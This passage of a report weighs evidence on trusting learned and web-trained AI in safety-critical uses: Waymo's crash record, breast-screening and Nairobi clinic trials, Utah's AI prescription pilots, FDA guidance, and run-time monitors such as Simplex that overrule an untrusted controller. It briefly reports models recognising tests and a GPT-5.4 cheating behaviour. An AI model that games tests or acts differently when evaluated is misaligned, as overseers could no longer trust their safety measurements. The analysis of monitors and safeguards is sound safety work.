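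Testers can also make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's deployment simulation recreates the conditions of real use as closely as possible, and Digital Today reports that it sharply reduced how often models recognised a test. It also predicted most risks well. The predicted rate differed from the real one by a factor of ten or more in only one case, a form of cheating by GPT-5.4 that OpenAI called "Calculator Hacking". Such forecasts are useful for a chatbot, but for a safety function an error of a factor of ten is the difference between one SIL and the next.

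The most realistic test is real operation. According to mefby, EASA's draft allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers data in service, presumably without controlling anything. The test would contain nothing artificial for the model to detect, but the rule of three would still apply. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would collect 300,000 hours in about ten months. If nobody updated the model in that time, and someone able to notice its errors found none, the airline could claim a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate that aviation permits for a catastrophic failure.

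## What the record of driverless cars shows

People crash cars so often that a few thousand driverless cars can provide enough data within months for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a fleet of about that size and carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its record is the largest test so far of whether good performance can justify trusting a machine that learned from data. How far the results apply to training on web-scale data depends on which models are driving the cars.

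### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was as safe as human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

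It takes much longer to show that a fleet is better than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate is 20 per cent lower. Over 5 billion miles, one would expect about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (h − λ)]²

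Here *h* is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly calling the fleet safer to 5 per cent, while z₂ controls the chance of missing a real improvement. Setting z₂ to zero gives the 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80 per cent (z₂ = 0.842) takes 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, smaller improvements take many more miles to detect, and a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion.

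Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that their method ignores everything about a car except its miles, even though nobody would put a car on the road without other grounds for confidence. The conservative Bayesian formula takes such prior confidence into account. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that a car is ten times safer than human drivers needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. If she starts out 50 per cent confident, she needs about 300 million.

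### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, about 50 million of them since March. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It doesn't correct the other two categories, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

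| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages (about 183, 80 and 3), with the human rates treated as exact. The last row is therefore based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That row could still change, because a crash enters the category only after Waymo obtains a police report describing an incapacitating injury or a death.

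Federal records list 797 collisions involving Waymo's cars in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But the federal order that requires these reports has counted almost any contact as a crash, and in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Nobody has comparable figures for minor collisions involving human drivers, so the useful comparisons are of crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

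The largest reduction is at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The smallest is in rear-end collisions, where it had 88 against an expected 169. In many of those, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo.

Waymo employees developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.14 million driverless miles, to October 2023. The team later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and broke it down by type of crash.

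Insurance claims are a partly independent check, because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of claims. In the larger one, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared only with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

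The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines federal reports for 2021 to 2024, counting only the crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 per cent, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4 per cent worse than human drivers. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, finds that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

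### What can be said about deaths

Waymo's cars have now driven roughly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit him.

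In both cases somebody else drove into the Waymo. The deaths still count, because the human death rate also includes crashes that the driver could not have avoided. If these are the only two deaths, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. So the record can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in more or fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test this, and reports deaths only together with serious injuries. With no further deaths, the upper limit would fall to the human rate at about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at its present pace.

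The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for one company's fleet. It covers driving on rural roads and freeways. It also counts each death once against the miles driven by every vehicle in the country, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving any of its cars, no matter how many other vehicles were involved. A fair benchmark would count every vehicle in a fatal crash, which would make the human rate higher.

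The three serious crashes are better evidence, since whatever prevents serious injuries usually also prevents deaths. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the company's simulator reproduces the original crashes.

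### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped, Quartz (2026) notes. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo responds that the human benchmark comes from the same places, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. A different kind of road in the same city can also be a problem. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how the cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix.

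Waymo's role in producing the evidence matters less since the IIHS study. Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check how it sorts them, but they have to trust its mileage figures, which no regulation requires companies to disclose. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other driverless company because none had released its driverless mileage. Waymo's results therefore provide no evidence about its rivals, including Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

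Some critics quoted by Infobae say that the comparison mainly shows the value of expensive sensors and automatic emergency braking, since the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Emergency braking cannot explain most of the gap. By Waymo's figures, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those are about a quarter of all crashes. The Swiss Re results for newer cars also suggest that braking is not the main explanation. The effect of the sensors is harder to rule out. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and no study has compared them with attentive people driving cars that have the same equipment. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

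Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker when they can't interpret a situation. Waymo says an outside audit found this arrangement consistent with good practice and the cars genuinely autonomous. But the crash record reflects both the cars and the remote workers, and the audit does not show what the crash rate would be without the workers.

A more basic problem is that Waymo updates its software often but pools the crashes of every version it has released. A strict assessor would start counting again after each change. Waymo replies that researchers have long pooled different makers' versions of emergency braking, and that dividing the miles would leave too few for each version. A rough comparison of Waymo's published totals for March and June suggests that its cars had about 27 injury crashes in the latest 50 million miles, 83 per cent fewer than the 160 or so that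 human drivers would have had. This gives no sign that recent versions are worse, but an update could introduce a rare and deadly fault without noticeably changing the number of injuries in one quarter.

The crash figures also omit dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past such a bus about twenty times. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, and in December Waymo issued a recall to update the software in more than 3,000 cars. The district reported further violations after Waymo had changed the software. The cars did not hit any children, so the violations did not affect the crash comparison.

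Philip Koopman, a car-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down such cases. He has a point about the school buses. People also pass them illegally millions of times a year, and Waymo's rate may be no worse, but its whole fleet had the same fault. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, wrote in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that driverless cars replace driving errors with coding errors. A coding error can put every car at risk at once, as with the 1,000 clinics that share one medical model. Waymo's injury rate shows that such errors have been rare or mild so far. Because the cars share code, however, that record is weaker evidence about future errors than the same number of miles driven by independent human drivers would be.

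### How much web-trained models decide in these cars

For most of its history, Waymo trained its networks mainly on recordings from its own cars. These recordings are more like the runway photographs than like web text, because Waymo knows which car and sensor made each one, and when, even if nobody has looked at every frame.

In *EMMA* (2024), Waymo's researchers adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model trained on web data, to plan a car's path directly from camera images. EMMA did well on standard driving benchmarks, but it could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. It was a research project, and Waymo did not present it as ready to control a car.

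A year later, Waymo described a more limited use of Gemini in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its driving system now uses the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of this model combines camera, lidar and radar data to support fast reactions. Another is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data. It is meant for rare scenes that require general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that is technically clear. Both parts feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains smaller models that run in the car to imitate the large one. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

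Web data has some influence on Waymo's driving, through a model that works alongside other sensors and is subject to a check. Waymo's description gives no figure for how often the web-trained model changes what a car does. The company also pools crash data across software versions, so its crash figures don't distinguish miles driven with the model from miles driven without it.

Other companies give web-trained models a larger role, but mostly with a person supervising or in cars not yet on sale. The British company Wayve tested LINGO-2 on public roads in 2024. This single model drives and explains its driving in words. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software, together with lidar, in a driver-assistance system from its 2027 financial year.

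Nvidia's Alpamayo, first released in 2025, is built on a vision-language model and reasons in words about a scene before choosing a path. Nvidia presented it as a model that carmakers could use to train smaller ones, not to run in the car itself. In the Mercedes-Benz cars that use Nvidia's driving software, a conventional safety system runs alongside the learned driving system, and the driver has to stay attentive.

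Tesla relies more completely on a learned model than Waymo does, and uses cameras without lidar. It trains the model mainly on video from its customers' cars. Most owners have to supervise the system, so its safety record reflects their attention as well as the software. If Tesla showed that its driverless cars were safe, that would be strong evidence for training on vast amounts of data that nobody has checked item by item. It would be weaker evidence for training on web data, which may be false or planted and was not recorded for driving.

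The Waymo record counts against the critics' third premise at the failure rates of ordinary traffic. Operating experience has shown a large improvement over human drivers on injuries, and an assessor can accept that result without understanding the networks. But this evidence did not exist before the first driverless trips, so it could not have justified them. Waymo bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests and analysis, and uses crash data as a check afterward. It also built up its service one mapped area at a time. The record supports that whole method, including the sensors and the remote workers.

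The record of driverless cars shows very little about web-trained models on their own. Waymo could find out more by adding the Gemini-based part to its cars and changing nothing else. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the cars would then have to drive about 185 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the addition had cut injury crashes by a fifth. At the present pace, the entire fleet would take most of a year to drive that far, and Waymo could make no other software updates in the meantime.

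## What trials and pilots in medicine show

Waymo's analysts had to build their human benchmark from police records, and much of the argument about their result is over whether that benchmark is fair. Medical researchers can often avoid this argument by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether each patient gets the new treatment or the usual one. Large groups chosen this way will be much alike in age, health and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. A clear difference in their outcomes must then come from the treatment, and researchers can establish this without knowing how the treatment was made.

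An accuracy test, such as the one Epic ran on its sepsis model, measures how often a system is right on old records or images. Unlike a trial, it leaves out the people who will use the system. A doctor may ignore a correct alert, or abandon a correct diagnosis because the system gave a different one. A trial measures how both mistakes affect patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden's screening programme, although very few show cancer. Lund University's MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which ones need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

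The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and later excluded 19. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

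The first analysis, a safety check, covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider once the researchers had results for all participants.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
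| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Interval cancers are often aggressive, and they include those that screening missed.

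The rates in the table correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. AusDoc's headline reports this as a 12 per cent cut, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than reading by two radiologists, and it did. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. AusDoc also reports 21 per cent fewer large interval tumours and 27 per cent fewer of the more aggressive types, but those percentages are based on even fewer cases.

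Radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never caused trouble, and the trial can't show which. The position paper argues that they would have turned up later, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

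The makers of the software used in MASAI trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. A radiologist still read every image. MASAI therefore does not show that web-scale data is adequate. But the trial's result would still hold if the makers had lost all their training records, just as doctors could trust aspirin, in London's example, before anyone could explain it. A web-trained model that did equally well in a trial like this would deserve the same trust for the same job.

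### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its first decision aid followed fixed decision trees, which could not handle the variety of patients' problems. Penda then added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked, and audited 100 randomly chosen cases. The results encouraged Penda to continue, but even if the audit had found no harm in those 100 cases, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 3 per cent.

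*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, tested the next version, AI Consult. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to check the clinician's notes at several points in the visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal based on the seriousness of any problem it found, and the clinician decided how to respond.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and independent doctors then looked for errors in the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Penda estimated that using it everywhere would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

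This result supports the case for web-trained models more strongly than any evidence from driving. Penda could not have inspected GPT-4o's training data, yet the model helped clinicians make fewer mistakes with real patients.

The doctors who counted the errors worked from written notes, however, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The study also randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients, so its results are less precise than 39,849 visits suggest. It was too small to settle whether patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

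The result also depends on the tool's role. AI Consult was a second check on a clinician who had already examined the patient. If it missed an error, the patient was usually no worse off than without it, and the clinician could overrule a false warning. A model that made the decision alone would have neither advantage, even if it were equally accurate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A 2024 Utah law allows officials to suspend certain rules for companies testing AI services. One of the first medical agreements under the law was with Doctronic, whose system uses language models to question patients. The pilot began around the start of 2026.

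The system may renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the original list at 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A patient pays $4, answers questions about symptoms and history, and either gets the renewal or goes to a physician.

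Physicians check every renewal at first. According to Stanford, they review the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes 250 advance reviews for each class of drug, followed by random checks on about 10 per cent of renewals. The difference matters because 250 advance reviews in total would average fewer than two for each of the 192 drugs.

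About three months in, the state office in charge reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. A practitioner was still authorising every request, so the lack of known incidents is mostly evidence about the AI and the practitioner together. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers hired to attack the system had found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

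TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. They thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overcautious.

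These figures imply that without advance review, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a physician wanted to look into further in about one of every fifteen requests. Many of those renewals would have been harmless, and Doctronic's analyses for the state in the early months rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". But before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The two rates measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the system got worse, but it does show that the urgent care figure was a poor predictor of how the system would perform on renewals.

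Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known about it either. Even with some errors, the AI could be safer than the present arrangement, since human clinicians also make mistakes with renewals and patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. The pilot as described can't show whether the AI is safer because it has no randomly chosen comparison group.

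Utah has set clearer conditions for another company, Legion, whose pilot covers psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the system's decisions on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, and then on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. A system could pass the second stage with nine disagreements, which would put the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true rate of disagreement at about 1.6 per cent. That is a reasonable limit for errors that only cause inconvenience, but it is too high for dangerous mistakes.

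The state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the Doctronic pilot to stop. It said nobody had told it about the agreement until afterwards, and that renewing a prescription involves checking doses, side effects and new drug interactions. The state kept the pilot going but later dropped two drugs from it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

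Another complaint concerns liability. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures someone. The insurance doesn't resolve that question, because an insurer normally pays only when its customer is liable. Mello also warns that once people have accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

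The programme grew in October 2026, when an app from Nolla Health began writing first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10 per cent each month. Acne treatments are a sensible starting point because their likely side effects are redness and peeling, but a good record with them would be weak evidence of how safely AI could prescribe heart drugs.

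### What the FDA asks for

Utah can waive only its own laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices nationwide, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The FDA has no separate requirements for devices built on language models. Their makers must use the existing routes to market and show that the finished product is safe and effective. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a nonbinding discussion paper for its advisers, the FDA acknowledged that developers of such models typically cannot know everything in their training data. It said that an application may need to describe the methods and data behind the foundation model "as reasonably as possible".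 It also accepted that a manufacturer might struggle to get this information from another company.

A second discussion paper, in August 2026, gave more detail on how the FDA might test these products. The agency would examine the final device as patients or doctors would use it, not just the foundation model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) compares the idea to a doctor's training. The device would first go through standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and its maker would then confirm the results in realistic conditions. That could mean running the device silently alongside normal care or, for some products, conducting a full clinical study.

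The paper suggests a confidential file for training data that the device manufacturer does not hold. The company behind the foundation model could send the FDA details of its training data's provenance, known weaknesses and test results, and device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how a gelatine capsule manufacturer tells the FDA, but not the drug company, how it makes the capsule. The file would be voluntary, and a provenance record would not show that the data were accurate. EASA, by contrast, expects an applicant to demonstrate the quality of a runway camera's training data.

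The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A specialist in device regulation notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The comment period closed in October. Formal guidance could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

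Whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses a language model depends on how such a device is defined. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none enabled by generative AI. Yet UpDoc, which makes an app for people with type 2 diabetes, describes its product as the first cleared medical software that lets patients converse with language models.

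Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model or its training data, and marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The FDA's 2024 paper reserved the term "GenAI-enabled" for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and officials may have decided that UpDoc's conversation is not integral. But patients can report their blood sugar by voice, so a misheard number could still lead the algorithm to a wrong dose.

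Other recent FDA decisions are easy to misread. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, but its developers trained it on chest X-rays, as Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. Several products that draft radiology reports have "breakthrough" status, which gives their developers closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit sale. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes how guidance from January 2026 may leave some language-model tools that advise doctors outside device regulation, so that they need no authorisation.

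### How far a good result carries

A trial measures results only for the patients, staff and software that took part. For breast screening, there is some evidence from a second country. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists screened more than 460,000 women and chose when to use an AI system. They found about 18 per cent more cancers with it. This suggests that the general approach can work in more than one country, but the German programme used a different product and did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence of how either product would perform in a third country.

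The Kenyan result may apply less well elsewhere, and only local tests could show how well. Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors. AI Consult would have fewer errors to prevent in a clinic whose staff make fewer, but its false warnings would take up just as much time. Its advice on local diseases and drug supplies might also be worse than in Kenya, or better in a country like the United States, since the web contains far more about American medicine than Kenyan.

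AI software may also be updated before a trial of it ends. MASAI began recruiting in 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, and a language model would have gone through many versions in that time. The makers of mammography software can partly solve this problem by running a new version on the trial's stored images, because they already know which women developed cancer. This would reveal a serious loss of accuracy within days, but it would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

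Developers can't fully test a new model on old conversations, because if it asks a patient a different question, the transcript doesn't contain her answer. They have to use actors or simulated patients, or collect new cases. The FDA's August paper proposes repeating the original tests after each change, which would catch a general decline but might miss a new mistake that the tests don't cover.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose that one prescription renewal in 100,000 leads to a death under ordinary care, and that an AI doubles the rate. A conventional trial would need about 2.4 million patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. MASAI, which was very large for a trial, had about 53,000 in each group. A trial will also include few people who take uncommon medicines, and false statements in training data may do the most damage in those cases.

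Medicine has the same difficulty with drugs, and relies on doctors to report problems after approval. The antibiotic chloramphenicol destroys the bone marrow of perhaps one patient in 30,000. No ordinary trial would have found that, but doctors noticed within a few years of its launch because the condition is unusual. Mistakes by a prescribing AI may be less conspicuous. If it renews a blood-pressure drug that an older patient should have stopped taking, she may faint and break a hip, but this is common at her age, so nobody would have much reason to check the software. A random check of 10 per cent of renewals would probably miss hers.

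## Technical safeguards around a model that is not trusted

Random checks on prescriptions find some of an AI's mistakes, but only after patients have the pills. Engineers can often check every command to a machine before it takes effect and block the dangerous ones. The critics' fourth premise is that neither such safeguards nor human approval can make up for unverified data. For technical safeguards, this is true of only some hazards.

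### A simple controller that can overrule a clever one

In run-time assurance, a separate mechanism watches a system in operation and overrides its main controller when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the rescue of a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the path of its own escape manoeuvre with a map of the terrain. It needed no information about what the pilot was thinking, so it could do the same job with a neural network at the controls.

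The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the everyday work, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A safe controller does little more than keep the system out of danger, and is simple enough for engineers to verify. A runtime monitor switches control between the two. In a variant called shielding, the monitor blocks or modifies individual commands and leaves the high-performance controller running. Zheng and colleagues, who want to use foundation models as the high-performance controller, describe the aim as separating capability from authority.

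The monitor has to act before the danger arrives. A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared can stop within *d* metres only if its speed *v* satisfies

v² ≤ 2ad

If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and a wall is 25 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, no controller can stop the car before it hits the wall. So the monitor must keep checking whether the safe controller could still stop the car in time, and hand over control just before that becomes impossible.

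Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safeguard does not become harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when the main controller changes. That is a great advantage with models that suppliers update every few months. But Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. The safeguard also adds parts that can fail or be attacked, so they advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

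### A pump and a pressure trip

In a hypothetical water plant, a foundation model sets the speed of a pump that fills a pressure vessel. The model reads demand forecasts, electricity prices and the operators' notes, and picks a speed that saves energy. The vessel can withstand 10 bar. It has its own pressure sensor, connected to a relay that can cut the pump's power. The model can't control the sensor or the relay.

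One night the model misreads a maintenance note and runs the pump at full speed while the outlet valve is closed. The pressure climbs by 0.4 bar per second, the fastest this pump can raise it. The relay needs half a second to act and the pump needs two seconds to run down, so the pressure can rise by at most 1 bar after it reaches the trip point. The sensor may also read up to 0.5 bar too low. To keep the pressure from exceeding 10 bar, the engineers had to set the trip at 8.5 bar or lower, and they chose 8. The relay cuts the power, the pressure peaks below 10 bar, and the pump stays off until a person has found the cause and reset it.

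The claim that the pump cannot burst the vessel rests on the vessel's strength, the pump's maximum output, the sensor's accuracy and the speed of the relay and pump, all of which engineers can measure. It does not depend on the model, so it would be just as strong if the model had learned from false web pages or contained a planted backdoor.

The relay may be broken when the plant needs it, of course. Suppose it breaks once in 500 years on average, and nobody notices until the next annual test. Each breakdown then lasts half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for a thousandth of the time, which is the limit for SIL 3. If the model makes one dangerous mistake a year, the vessel will burst about once in 1,000 years. If the model makes one every day, nearly every breakdown of the relay will lead to a burst, but that is still only once in 500 years. The vessel cannot burst more often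 than the relay breaks, so in this example a model that is 365 times worse only doubles the risk. (This assumes that frequent use does not wear the relay out.)

A model that made one such mistake in ten years would reduce the risk to one burst in 10,000 years. But the plant could claim this reduction only if it had evidence of the model's reliability, and then the quality of the training data and the tests would matter again. The trip also protects against only one hazard. The model could still run the pump too slowly and leave a hospital without water, and the plant would need another safeguard against that.

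### Where the design stops working

Stopping the pump is safe, a cheap sensor measures the hazard directly, and the trip shares nothing important with the model. Many systems lack at least one of these advantages.

If the same pump supplied cooling water to a furnace, stopping it could cause an accident. The plant would need a spare pump, or a conventional controller to keep this one running at a fixed speed. A car can usually pull over, though stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than carrying on. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its safe controller might fly it in circles in clear air, which helps only until the fuel runs low. In medicine there may be no safe default. A patient with chest pain can die if a doctor sends her home with a heart attack or gives her a clot-dissolving drug she does not need.

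The more a backup controller has to do, the harder it is to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) offers a partial solution, which is to check for safety during operation instead of proving in advance that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so it may not hold for real aircraft if the model is inaccurate.

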